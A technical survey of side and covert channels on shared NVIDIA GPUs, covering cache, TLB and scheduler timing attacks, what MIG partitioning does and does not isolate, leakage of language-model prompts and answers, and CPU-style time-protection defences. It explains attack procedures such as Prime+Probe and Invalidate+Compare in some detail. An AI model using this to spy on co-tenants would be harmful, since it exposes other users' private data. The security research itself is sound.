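# Cache side channels on shared GPUs and the leaks that remain after hardware partitioning

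## What tenants share on a GPU and how timing reveals it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs thousands of simple threads in parallel. Data centres use GPUs heavily to train and run machine-learning models. Because GPUs are expensive and a single job often leaves much of one idle, cloud operators let several customers, or tenants, share one. Tenants have no reason to trust one another, and software normally stops them from reading each other's memory, but they still share caches, wires and queues. When one tenant's work delays another's by a few hundred clock cycles, the second tenant can measure the delay and infer something about what the first was doing. A side channel is a leak of this kind, through physical or timing effects and without the victim's cooperation.

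NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one data-centre GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units, cache and memory. A channel that still works after such a split is called a residual channel. Whether tenants who distrust each other can safely share a GPU depends largely on how many residual channels there are and what they reveal.

### One memory read, from the core to DRAM

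The read starts in a streaming multiprocessor (SM), the GPU's basic compute unit. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 SMs, according to *Behind Bars*, a study of cache isolation under MIG by Gu, Levine and colleagues. Each SM executes threads in groups of 32 and has a private first-level (L1) cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. If the L1 cache holds the value, the read ends there after about 31 clock cycles. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this time with probes written in the GPU's native machine code, so that the timer covered only the load.

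Programs use virtual addresses, which the hardware converts into physical ones. The L1 cache uses the virtual address to choose where to store data, but the next cache uses physical addresses, so a read that misses in L1 needs a translation. The GPU's memory management unit finds it by walking a page table, a tree of tables that the driver builds for each running program. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tree has five levels on the GPUs it studied and that most pages cover 2 MB. A walk is slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), starting with a small one for each SM. *CUTHERMO* (2025), a paper on memory profiling, cites earlier measurements in which a read from GPU memory took about 350 cycles when a TLB held the translation and about 1,000 when none did. A TLB is therefore a cache whose hits and misses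 a program can time.

The request then travels over the crossbar, the on-chip network between the SMs and the second-level (L2) cache. On an undivided GPU, all SMs share the L2 cache. It consists of slices (80 on the H100), and a hash of the address bits determines which slice serves each address. On an L2 miss, a memory controller fetches the data from the GPU's own DRAM.

On several data-centre GPUs, the cache slices form two halves, each closer to some of the SMs, so a hit can take quite different times depending on which half holds the data. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguished near hits from far hits on the A100 and the newer H800 in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*. Wang and Zhou's group did the same on the H20, a Hopper GPU like the H800 and H100.

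| Where the read ends (latency in cycles) | A100, Luo and colleagues | H800, Luo and colleagues | H20, Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 cache | 32–33 | 32–33 | 31 |
| L2 cache, near half | 208 | 258 | 276 |
| L2 cache, far half | 357 | 414 | 446 |
| DRAM, through the near half | 475 | 556 | 530–570 |
| DRAM, through the far half | 623 | 744 | 700–750 |

On the H800, a miss in the near half takes about 300 cycles longer than a hit, or roughly 170 nanoseconds at the chip's top clock speed. An ordinary program running on the GPU can easily measure this difference because it can read a cycle counter without special privileges. But accessing the far half adds about 156 cycles, so telling hits from misses requires first knowing which half a line is in.

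Some reads go to the CPU's memory instead. On most servers they travel over PCIe, the general-purpose bus between a CPU and its devices. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes the hardware-assisted version of this path. The device checks a local cache of host address translations, requests the translation from a unit on the host if it isn't cached, and then reads the physical address across the link. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU, uses a faster link called NVLink-C2C, which is coherent, meaning the hardware keeps the two processors' views of memory consistent.

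The GPU can access its own memory much faster than the CPU's, even though the two share an address space. In *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) ran a simple streaming computation on Grace Hopper's successor. The computation reached 3,963 GB/s from the GPU's memory, thirteen times the 304 GB/s it reached from the CPU's. The driver can move a page from one memory to the other, so a program that times its reads can also tell which memory currently holds a page.

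### Sets, ways and eviction

A cache holds data in lines, which are 128 bytes each in the GPU's L1. Searching the whole cache on every read would take too long, so each address maps to a small group of places, called a set, and its line can be stored only there. The number of places in a set is its number of ways. The H100's L1 cache has 512 sets of four ways, and its L2 cache has sixteen ways per set. When a new line arrives at a full set, the cache evicts, or removes, an old one. The L2 cache evicts the line that has gone unread the longest, a rule called least recently used (LRU). The L1 cache uses a variant that favours keeping lines a program has read more than once.

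Wang and colleagues demonstrated eviction in the L1 cache with a short test. They read a target line, then read other lines from the same set one at a time, and timed the target again. After three such lines, the target was still a 31-cycle hit. The fourth evicted it. Lines from a different set never evicted it, no matter how many they read.

In that test, one program evicts its own data. Prime+Probe uses the same procedure with two programs. An attacker fills a set, waits, and then times reads of its own lines to see whether a victim has displaced any. Suppose a shared cache has four-way sets and uses the LRU rule, and that a hit takes 250 cycles and a miss 550 (round numbers for illustration). The attacker has four lines, A1 to A4, that map to one set, and fills the set by reading them in that order.

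After a pause, the attacker reads the lines back in reverse, from A4 to A1, and adds up the time. If the victim did not access the set, all four reads hit and take 1,000 cycles in total. If the victim read one line of its own that maps to the set, that line replaced A1, the oldest, so the attacker gets three hits and one miss, which take 1,300 cycles. Each additional victim line adds another 300 cycles, so the attacker can work out from the total how many lines the victim read, up to four.

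Probing in reverse order lets the attacker tell how many lines the victim read. Had the attacker started with A1, the miss would have reloaded A1 and evicted A2. Reading A2 would then have missed and evicted A3, and so on through the set. The total would be 2,200 cycles whether the victim had read one line or four. In either order, the set ends up holding A1 to A4 again, so the attacker can repeat the measurement.

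The attacker learns from one round only that something touched the set during the pause, and on a busy GPU it may have been a third tenant. The victim's data stay hidden, and so does the exact address, since a great many addresses map to the same set. The attacker has to repeat the measurement over many sets and intervals until a pattern of activity appears. To do any of this, the attacker must first find lines that collide in the L2 cache, where placement depends on physical addresses that a program cannot see. Researchers have managed this on undivided GPUs. Under MIG, as Gu and colleagues point out, tenants in different instances no longer share any L2 sets, so Prime+Probe on that cache fails.

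### Who is signalling, and through what

A side channel leaks the victim's data by accident, whereas a covert channel has a sender that deliberately modulates a shared resource and a cooperating receiver that measures it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey of attacks and defences by Wang and Oswald (2024), gives the usual names for the sender and receiver, trojan and spy. With the four-way set above, the trojan could read a line of its own to send a 1 and do nothing to send a 0. Covert channels matter when hostile code already runs inside the victim's instance, say in a tampered library, and can read secrets there but has no network connection to send them out.

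The two kinds of channel also support different conclusions. A working covert channel proves that a resource connects two tenants, and its speed in bits per second measures how well a cooperative sender can use it. Neither the channel nor its speed proves that an ordinary program leaks information, because an ordinary program doesn't try to produce a clean signal. Gu et al. and Nazaraliyev et al. therefore both report a covert-channel speed and then run separate experiments on victims that do not cooperate.

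Channels also differ in their physical cause. Prime+Probe relies on stored state. The victim's read changes what the cache holds, and the change remains until something overwrites it, so the attacker can check for it later. Other channels rely on contention, where two tenants use the same wire, port or queue at the same moment and one has to wait, which leaves no trace once the traffic stops.

Contention can occur inside a cache without any eviction. Atomic operations, which read and update a value in one indivisible step, execute in the L2 slice that holds the value's cache line. Two atomic operations on different lines in the same slice slow each other down. Wang and colleagues used this slowdown to map the H20. They timed every ordered pair among 1,024 addresses, found 12,288 pairs that collided, and calculated from that count that the chip has 96 active slices. They measured only their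 own traffic, but the same kind of delay can carry information between tenants that share a slice.

Which defences can work depends on whether a leak comes from stored state or from contention. Clearing a cache between tenants removes stored state but doesn't prevent contention. If each tenant has its own cache sets, tenants can't evict each other's data, but they may still compete for a link or queue further along. One mechanism can leak through both stored state and contention. In Grace Hopper's page migration, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found one channel that evicts entries from a shared table of counters and another that delays a shared driver.

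### Four ways to share a GPU

By default, tenants share a GPU through time slicing. Every program runs in a context, the GPU's counterpart of an operating-system process, and a hardware scheduler gives the contexts turns. Kubernetes, software that places containers on servers, can use time slicing to advertise one GPU as several replicas. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) states that all processes get an equal share of time and that the replicas have neither memory isolation nor fault isolation. Contexts do have separate address spaces, according to *Concepts*, a chapter of NVIDIA's MIG guide, so the lack of memory isolation presumably means that no replica has memory reserved for it. Tenants take turns computing, so they do not compete for the SMs at the same instant, but cached data can outlast a turn unless something clears it. The engines that copy data follow their own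 schedule, so one tenant's transfer can overlap with another's computation.

The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs from different processes run at the same time, even on the same SM. An administrator can cap how much of the GPU each process uses, but the cap does not reserve any of the GPU for that process. Processes still share memory bandwidth, caches and memory capacity, which makes both stored-state and contention channels possible. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, *When to Use MPS*, each client has a fully isolated address space. Zhang and Allen's group wrote in 2023 that MPS provides no address-space isolation, and the survey by Wang and Oswald repeats this, but the current documentation is the source to rely on.

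Zhang and colleagues' other objection, poor error containment, still stands because a fatal fault in one client reaches every client on that GPU. MPS is meant for cooperating programs, and by default it serves only one user's processes at a time. An optional mode admits several users, which NVIDIA describes as "dropping isolation between users".

Virtual GPU (vGPU) gives each virtual machine what looks like its own GPU. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists three modes. In the time-sliced mode, each machine keeps a fixed block of GPU memory for as long as its virtual GPU exists, while the machines take turns on the SMs. In the MIG-backed mode, each machine has its own MIG instance and all of them run in parallel. In the third mode, available on two Blackwell server cards, several machines take turns on one MIG instance. A tenant therefore can't judge much about side channels without knowing which mode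 the operator uses.

MIG divides the hardware spatially, so tenants in different instances compute at the same time on different SMs, with separate L2 slices and memory controllers. The smallest instance on a 40 GB A100 has a seventh of the SMs and an eighth of the memory and L2 cache. If the division were complete, tenants in different instances would have no shared state to inspect and could not contend for the same hardware.

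### Kernel launches and the rhythm of a language model

Several of the channels that cross MIG expose when a tenant starts work rather than individual memory reads. On a GPU the unit of work is the kernel, a function that the CPU starts and the GPU executes (unrelated to an operating-system kernel). To launch one, the CPU program specifies the function and the number of threads it needs. NVIDIA's CUDA software passes the request to the driver, the driver sends a launch command to the GPU, and the GPU spreads the threads over its SMs. A typical program allocates GPU memory, copies its input there, launches one or more kernels and copies the results back.

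Machine-learning programs launch many kernels in quick succession, since each matrix multiplication or normalisation may be a separate kernel. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 launches during a single inference run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, compared with 905 calls to the most common memory-copy function. Some kernels take longer than others, so the gaps between launches vary in a pattern that differs from model to model. An attacker who can record the gaps can compare them with recordings of known models, a technique called fingerprinting.

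The timing of kernel launches also changes as a language model answers a prompt. The model works with tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. In the decode phase, it then produces the answer one token at a time, using the cache in a new pass for each token. Prefill kernels tend to run longer because they process the entire prompt, so their launches are further apart than those of the short decode kernels.

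In a trace of launch activity, prefill therefore appears as a sparse stretch and decode as a dense one. The dense stretch grows with every output token, so its length can be used to estimate the length of the answer. The sparse stretch can be used to estimate prompt length in the same way, although some models finish prefill too quickly for this. Gu and colleagues, for example, found it very hard to infer input length for Llama-3.2 1B. Serving several prompts together also makes inference harder, because the answers finish at different times and the attacker cannot tell which length belongs to which prompt.

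## What cache attacks recover from an unpartitioned GPU

Researchers have attacked shared GPUs without MIG since 2017, and their results are the baseline for judging what partitioning prevents. The first attacks only sent data between two cooperating programs, but the most recent ones identify the websites open on other users' virtual desktops and recover much of the text that language models generate for them.

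### From covert channels to a spy on another GPU

*Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2017) presented the first covert channels between two programs on one GPU. The sender and receiver had to run on the same SMs, so the researchers launched test kernels and recorded where each block of threads ran. They found that the GPU assigns one program's blocks to the SMs in turn and gives a second program whatever room is left. Two programs that each launch one small block per SM therefore share every SM.

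The channel ran through a small cache for constants, which the sender either filled or left alone. On two of the three GPUs this cache held only 2 KB, so it was easy to fill. Naghibijouybari and colleagues also built channels through the arithmetic units and through memory, and reached more than 4 megabits per second without errors. They ran both programs as parallel streams of work inside one process so that the same method would work on their oldest GPU. The experiment therefore showed that the hardware could carry a signal, but did not show that it could do so between fully separate tenants.

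A year later, in *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari and three co-authors attacked victims that do not cooperate with the spy. Their spy read NVIDIA's performance counters, which record totals such as the number of memory operations, and tracked how much GPU memory was free. According to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), this let the spy fingerprint websites, recover information about keystrokes and infer the number of neurons in a small neural network. NVIDIA restricted the counters to privileged users in response, but another group later got around the restriction by installing an older driver in its own virtual machine.

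NVIDIA could restrict the counters because programs read them through the driver. A program can time its own memory reads without special permission, so leaks through the cache itself are harder to close. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated such a leak on NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs joined by fast NVLink connections. A program on one GPU can reserve memory on a linked GPU and read it over the connection. The researchers found that the L2 cache of the GPU holding the memory stores the data, whichever GPU requested it. An attacker can therefore run Prime+Probe on a linked GPU's cache without running anything on that GPU.

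They first built a covert channel, in which a remote hit took about 630 cycles and a miss about 950. Using four cache sets, they reported 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors. That speed is hard to reconcile with those latencies. A P100 runs at roughly 1.5 GHz, so four sets that each need at least 630 cycles per bit could carry at most about 1.2 megabytes per second. The true figure may be 3.95 megabits per second, not megabytes.

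The side-channel results do not depend on that number. Dutta and colleagues monitored 256 cache sets while a victim ran one of six sample programs, such as matrix multiplication, and a classifier identified the program correctly in 99.91% of 7,200 test traces. They also monitored the training of a small neural network. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the hidden layer to 10,197 with 512, enough to distinguish four layer sizes. The program test was easy, though, because the six programs were very different and the machine was otherwise quiet, whereas a real server would be noisier.

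The P100 has no MIG, so the researchers could only argue about how MIG would affect the attack. They wrote that MIG did not support multi-GPU systems and that, even if it had, it would not have separated reads arriving from another GPU. If the first point holds, turning MIG on also removes the link the attack uses. Only operators whose customers need several GPUs to work together would then remain exposed, since they can't give up that link.

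### Crowded cache sets and unreliable clocks

On linked GPUs, the attacker can sample the cache while the victim is computing. When tenants take turns on a single GPU, the attacker can observe the cache only once per turn. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) identifies what makes that observation difficult to interpret and shows how to make it without a timer.

An attacker needs groups of addresses that map to the same L2 set, and can find them by trial without knowing the undocumented hash that assigns addresses to sets. The researchers could not work out the hash, partly because the number of sets in the GPUs they tested is not a power of two, which rules out the usual simple formulas. The groups were the same on every card of a given model, whatever the brand, and NVIDIA's driver allocates physical memory in a predictable order, so an attacker can find the groups once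 on a private machine and use them against other machines with the same GPU.

The victim's own activity is a bigger problem. A turn usually lasts a millisecond or more, long enough for thousands of threads to touch nearly every set in the cache. The attacker therefore learns little from whether the victim used a particular set, and has to measure how heavily the victim used it.

Timing is unreliable too, because a GPU's cycle counter speeds up and slows down with the chip's clock. An RTX 3080, a consumer card, runs at between 210 and 2,100 MHz. An L2 hit at top speed takes about 530 cycles, roughly the same as a miss at around 550 MHz. On the newer RTX 4060, the counter also stops during other programs' time slices.

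Invalidate+Compare checks data instead of using a timer. When a cache evicts a line that a program has changed, it normally saves the new value to memory first. NVIDIA GPUs since Ampere also have an instruction that discards a cached line without saving it. The attacker changes a value, waits for the victim's turn to pass, discards the line and reads the address again.

If the old value comes back, the change was still in the cache and has been lost, so the victim didn't evict the line. If the new value comes back, the cache had already evicted the line and written it to memory, which means the victim used that set. With seven changed lines per set, the attacker gets a score from 0 to 7 for how many the victim evicted.

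The researchers tested the method on consumer cards, with the spy running as an ordinary program on the victim's computer. The spy recorded cache activity for five seconds while Chrome loaded one of 50 popular websites, and a classifier then identified the site. Average accuracy was 98.4% on an RTX 3060, 98.9% on an RTX 3080 and 99.0% on an RTX 4060, compared with 2% for random guessing. A classifier trained on one computer reached 97.7% on another with the same GPU model.

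Websites change, however, and after a week the accuracy on the RTX 3080 had dropped to 82.4%. The classifier also only had to choose among the 50 sites it knew, while a real victim may visit other sites. Every fingerprinting result in this section has this limitation.

They also tried to read what a user typed on an on-screen keyboard, where each key redraws a different part of the screen. They identified single letters with 83.1%, 98.1% and 67.7% accuracy on the three cards. Accuracy was lowest on the RTX 4060, probably because the spy monitored only 1,472 of its cache's 12,288 sets. When they tried to recover four common passwords on each card, they made at least one mistake in each of the twelve attempts, although they got six of the seven keystrokes for "123456" on the RTX 3080. Even a partial result like this greatly reduces the number of passwords an attacker has to try.

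Zhang and colleagues suggested that the method would also work between virtual machines that share a GPU, but they did not test this. MIG would defeat this method, as it defeats Prime+Probe on the L2 cache, but none of the three cards supports MIG.

### A neighbour's virtual desktop

In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (2026), Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked one virtual machine from another on an NVIDIA A10, a card that cloud companies often divide among customers with time-sliced vGPU. They copied a configuration that Microsoft Azure sells, in which each virtual machine gets 8 GB, a third of the card's memory. The attacker had no access to the victim's machine.

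Because the machines take turns, the attacker has to rely on stored state rather than contention. Jin and colleagues chose the last-level TLB, which all of the A10's SMs share, over the L2 cache. A TLB entry covers far more memory than a cache line, so a few milliseconds of heavy work are less likely to overwrite everything the attacker left there. Researchers had also worked out how the GPU assigns addresses to TLB sets. Under vGPU, each program received the same virtual addresses every time it ran, so its traces looked alike across runs.

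The TLB has 256 sets of eight ways. With the usual 2 MB pages, an attacker would need 64 GB of memory to be sure of filling any chosen set, but a virtual machine on an A10 typically has 4 to 12 GB. Graphics software uses 64 KB pages, which reduce the requirement to 2 GB, and the researchers found that a computing program could use memory with these pages too. They then read their entries back in reverse order, as in the earlier four-way example, to count how many the victim had displaced. One full round took about 0.1 milliseconds, which fits within even the shortest turn they measured, about 1 millisecond.

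In a test of the attack on browsing, a classifier trained on traces of 100 websites from one virtual machine identified the correct site 91% of the time on traces from a different machine running Windows 11 and the Edge browser. It made no mistakes on 44 of the sites but was only 45% accurate on the worst two. This test is harder than training and testing on one machine, and closer to what an attacker would face.

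The second victim was playing Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game in which players often hide behind a wall and wait for an opponent. The attacker played in the same match and rented a virtual machine on the GPU that drew the victim's screen. TLB activity was visibly lower when the victim's character stood still.

To check a particular hiding place, the attacker walked to the other side of the wall. The game does not draw a character that the victim can't see, but it apparently does a little work to determine that the character is hidden, which slightly changed the activity in a few TLB sets. On each of four maps with six possible hiding places, the signal passed the detection threshold only at the correct place. Jin and colleagues published only one measurement per place, so it's unclear how often the method would fail in normal play.

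A third active customer would add noise. The researchers argue that this matters less on GPUs than on CPUs because GPU machines are expensive, so providers put fewer customers on each chip and customers give up their machines sooner. They ran the complete attacks only on their own server, but collected sample traces on commercial clouds.

After the researchers reported the attack, NVIDIA decided that it was not a bug, but said that newer GPU designs would isolate TLBs better. The researchers note that MIG was not an alternative for these victims because its instances did not support the graphics interfaces that desktops and games need. MIG might not have helped anyway, since *TunneLs for Bootlegging* had already found a TLB that MIG instances shared.

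### Measuring the length of a turn

The single-GPU attacks above all need a cache or similar store that keeps traces of the victim, but TIMESLICE-SANDWICH needs only a scheduler that gives programs turns of varying length. Kim and colleagues found that NVIDIA's scheduler lets a program run for at most about 2 milliseconds before another program gets a turn. A program that finishes sooner gives up the rest of its turn.

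The attacker exploits this with a loop that does nothing for 2.5 milliseconds. Because the loop doesn't fit into one turn, the GPU interrupts it, runs the victim, and then finishes the loop. If the victim ran for 0.5 milliseconds, the attacker measures about 3.2 milliseconds: 2.5 for the loop, 0.5 for the victim and 0.2 of overhead. By repeating the measurement, the attacker records how long the victim ran at each turn.

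The researchers used such records to identify which of 20 known neural-network designs a victim was training. The average F1 score was 94.40% across an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090. F1 combines the share of an attacker's guesses that are right with the share of true cases the attacker finds. The score hardly changed when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used. The attack can only identify a design from a list, and it does not recover the trained weights, which are usually the valuable part of a model.

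The attack identified which of 200 websites was open in Chrome on its first guess 92.11% of the time under ordinary time slicing and 93.56% of the time under MPS. It still worked under MPS because MPS doesn't cover graphics, so the browser and the attacker still took turns on the GPU. Compute programs under MPS don't take turns, so the attack can't use one to observe another.

Other programs running on the GPU weakened the attack considerably. Kim and colleagues ran one to three extra programs beside the victim on the RTX 4090. The average F1 score for neural networks was 85.87% when the attacker had prepared with the same number of extra programs and 67.67% when the number differed. The worst score was 50.16%, which is still ten times better than guessing. An attacker can partly correct for this because a standard NVIDIA tool shows ordinary users how many programs are running and how busy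 the GPU is.

This attack does not use the cache, so dividing the cache would not stop it. Kim and colleagues recommend MIG because separate instances do not take turns with each other, but their GeForce cards lack MIG and they did not test it. MIG would also protect only between instances. If several virtual machines take turns on one instance, as one vGPU mode allows, the same leak would presumably return.

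### Sparse attention and the words of an answer

The timing of kernel launches can reveal roughly how long a language model's answer is. *SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the content by exploiting sparse attention, a technique that speeds up models on long texts. An ordinary model reads its whole key-value cache for each new token, while a model with sparse attention reads only the entries for the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. The parts of memory the GPU reads therefore depend on what the text means.

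Chen and colleagues first showed this by inspecting a model directly, without an attack. They gave it two medical queries that differed only in whether they mentioned obesity or asthma, and the model relied on noticeably different parts of the same prompt. Even the output words "health" and "healthy" led it to select different parts.

The attacker runs an ordinary program that takes turns with the language model on an unpartitioned GPU. While the model reads the prompt, the attacker uses Invalidate+Compare to estimate how often the model reads each page of the key-value cache. While the model writes its answer, the attacker checks the TLB at each step to see which pages the model has just used. Each page holds data for several tokens, so a statistical step estimates which of those tokens the model selected. Classifiers trained on the attacker's own queries then turn the pattern into a guess.

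On average, the attack identified facts in the query correctly 90.9% of the time and recovered 87.3% of the answer. The tests covered three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with three kinds of sparse attention, using medical, financial and legal text. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 98.8% for the patient's illness (one of 60 possibilities) and from 55.2% to 99.8% for blood type (one of eight).

These figures depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The service must put the same publicly known prompt in front of every query and keep that stored prompt in the same memory from one query to the next. The attacker must also be able to calibrate the attack in advance on the same model and software. To recover the answers, the classifier chose from a limited list of tokens that the researchers had compiled for each task, which is much easier than choosing from a model's full vocabulary. The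 researchers also generated the medical queries from templates rather than collecting them from patients. The results are much more relevant to a specialised service with a fixed prompt, such as a medical assistant, than to a general chatbot.

MIG would probably stop only part of the attack. Separate L2 slices would hide the page counts that reveal facts about the query, but the answers leak through the TLB. Protecting the answers depends on whether instances also have separate TLBs.

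### The attacks by sharing mode

The last column of the table is inferred from MIG's design, since none of the results above comes from a partitioned GPU.

| How attacker and victim share | Study | What they share | What the attacker recovered | Would MIG separate it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two streams of work at once on one GPU | Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Caches, arithmetic units, memory | Covert messages at over 4 megabits per second | Largely, since instances have their own SMs, L2 slices and memory controllers |
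| Separate GPUs joined by NVLink | Dutta and colleagues | L2 cache of the victim's GPU | Which of 6 programs, 99.91% | No, according to the researchers, who say MIG does not support such systems |
| Turns on one GPU, same computer | Zhang and colleagues | L2 cache | Which of 50 websites, 98–99%; single letters, 68–98% | Yes |
| Turns on one GPU, same computer | Kim and colleagues | Scheduler | Which of 20 neural networks, F1 94.40%; which of 200 websites, 92–94% | Probably, between instances but not within one |
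| Turns on one GPU, language-model service | Chen and colleagues | L2 cache and TLB | Facts in queries, 90.9%; answers, 87.3% | L2 cache yes; TLB only if instances have their own |
| Turns on one GPU, separate virtual machines | Jin and colleagues | Last-level TLB | Which of 100 websites, 91%; a hidden player's position | Only if instances have their own TLB |

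## Why software isolation cannot close these channels

The attackers in the previous section succeeded without permission to read a victim's memory. They read their own memory or ran their own programs and measured how the victim's work affected the result. Jin, Guo and Zhang did this from one virtual machine while the victim worked in another.

Isolation software controls which addresses and services a program may use. An operating system gives each process its own address space, and a container adds a private view of the files and the network. A sandbox puts another layer of software between a program and the operating system, while a virtual machine runs a complete operating system on virtual hardware. The hardware checks each memory access against a page table and permits or refuses it.

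How long a permitted memory access takes depends on what the caches hold and who else is using the same wires at that moment, not on the page table. Even flawless memory protection would therefore permit every read in Prime+Probe.

### The confinement problem

This problem predates GPUs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. An operating system can block the obvious routes, such as writing a file or sending a message. But the program can also vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and another program can detect the resulting change in the machine's speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels, meaning channels "not intended for information transfer at all".

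Lampson also pointed out that noise does not close a channel. As long as one program has any effect on another's speed, a suitable code can get a message through, perhaps slowly. If a receiver guesses each bit correctly only 55% of the time, each attempt still carries about 0.007 bits by the standard formula of information theory. At a thousand attempts per second, that is about 7 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in under 40 seconds.

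Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what load the program may place on the machine. The operating system would then enforce that choice by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Lampson expected this to add high overhead, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for a limit on the channel's capacity.

In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he had doubts because users can also tell time from outside the system, and because closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

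### What sandbox developers promise

gVisor, an open-source sandbox for containers, is a useful test because its developers document its limits. It replaces much of the operating system's interface with its own implementation, so that a malicious program has fewer chances to exploit a bug in the real one. For GPU programs it has a proxy driver, which, according to gVisor's *GPU Support*, passes the program's requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host. The program's code then runs on the real GPU, where its memory reads do not go through gVisor at all. A blog post by gVisor (2023) accordingly attributes isolation on the GPU to the driver and the hardware, and not to the sandbox.

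On timing channels, gVisor's *Security Model* states, "In general, gVisor does not provide protection against hardware side channels". It advises operators to keep the host's software and firmware up to date, because a sandboxed program still benefits from the host's defences. It does not recommend virtual machines as the answer, because hardware virtualisation and memory encryption are not guaranteed to reduce the exposure.

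gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design proposal, lists as a non-goal any isolation between GPU workloads beyond what the driver and hardware provide. Similarly, under gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw generally gets an official vulnerability number only if it would not occur without gVisor, so a timing leak in the GPU itself would presumably not get one.

Google uses gVisor in its commercial Kubernetes service, but Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* advises customers not to use GPU time-sharing in sandboxed Pods (a Pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) because "the GPU isn't fully isolated between Pods".

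### Flushing, colouring and padding on a CPU

An operating system can do more than check permissions. In work on CPUs, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) argued in *No Security Without Time Protection* that operating systems should provide time protection alongside memory protection. This requires the system to reset hardware to a known state between programs that take turns using it, and to divide hardware strictly between programs that use it at the same time.

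In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) built this into seL4, a small operating-system kernel that already had machine-checked proofs of confidentiality, though these did not cover timing. At each switch between programs that don't trust each other, their version flushes (empties) the core's L1 caches, TLBs and branch predictor, which guesses which instructions come next. The larger caches would take too long to flush, so the system divides them by page colouring.

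Page colouring works because the operating system chooses where each page goes in physical memory. In a large cache, some of the address bits that select the set also belong to the page number, so the lines of one page can only occupy certain sets. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same colour. A cache of size S with w ways and pages of size P has S/(w × P) colours. The Intel Haswell chip in the experiments has a 256 KB, eight-way L2 cache and uses 4 KB pages, which gives eight colours. If two programs receive pages of different colours, they can't evict each other's lines.

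Flushing the L1 data cache creates another leak, because the cache has to write modified lines back before it discards them. A flush therefore takes longer if the previous program modified more data. On an Arm chip, a sender could use this delay to transmit 1.4 bits per turn. Ge and Chothia's group then padded every switch between programs to 62.5 microseconds, which is longer than the slowest flush, and could no longer detect the leak.

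Programs also share the operating system. Even when the programs' memory was coloured, system calls left traces in the cache sets that held the operating system's code and data, and a sender could use these traces to transmit 395 bits per second. Giving each program its own copy of the operating-system kernel removed that channel. The system still had to load, in a fixed pattern, the few data that the copies shared, and to stop one program from setting off interrupts during another's turn.

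The results for three structures on the Haswell chip show both the success and a gap. Leaks are measured in thousandths of a bit per symbol sent, and the figures in parentheses are the largest leaks that chance alone would explain.

| | No protection | Flush all caches, prefetcher off | Time protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 0.5 (0.5) | 16.8 (23.9) |
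| L2 cache | 2,700 | 2.3 (2.6) | 50.5 (3.7) |
| Time to switch to an idle program, before padding | 0.18 µs | 271 µs | 30 µs |

Colouring left a leak in the L2 channel, which it should have closed completely. Ge and colleagues suspected the data prefetcher, which loads data a program seems likely to need next. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4, still above the threshold of 4.1. The protection slowed programs only modestly. Most benchmarks ran less than 2% slower on half the cache, and the worst slowdown in a test of the complete system was 5.5%.

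The prefetcher is one example of a wider problem. Ge, Yarom and Heiser applied every reset that the manufacturers documented to three Intel processors and one Arm processor, and each still had at least one working channel. A later Intel update closed all the remaining channels they had observed on the two newer Intel designs, although doing so still required flushing the whole cache. Software therefore could not protect these chips until the manufacturer supplied the missing operation.

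Ge and colleagues proposed explicitly requiring manufacturers to let the operating system partition or reset every shared component, and to specify the longest time a reset can take. If the hardware itself moved a partition's boundaries in response to demand, the movement would be another channel. Heiser (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, later described time protection in formal terms so that it could be linked to seL4's existing proofs. According to the paper, the original experiment, which allowed only strict separation between programs, still left some vulnerability because the processors of the time lacked the necessary mechanisms.

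### The same techniques on a GPU

On an NVIDIA GPU, the driver and firmware do most of what an operating system does on a CPU, including allocating physical memory and scheduling work. A cloud operator can't add time protection to them the way researchers added it to seL4.

Flushing would require an operation that empties the L2 cache and every level of TLB whenever the GPU changes tenants. The delay could be acceptable. An H100 has 50 MB of L2 cache and memory bandwidth of about 3.35 TB per second, so writing back a completely modified cache would take at least 15 microseconds and refilling it another 15. Together, that is about 1.5% of a 2-millisecond turn, though a real flush would take longer.

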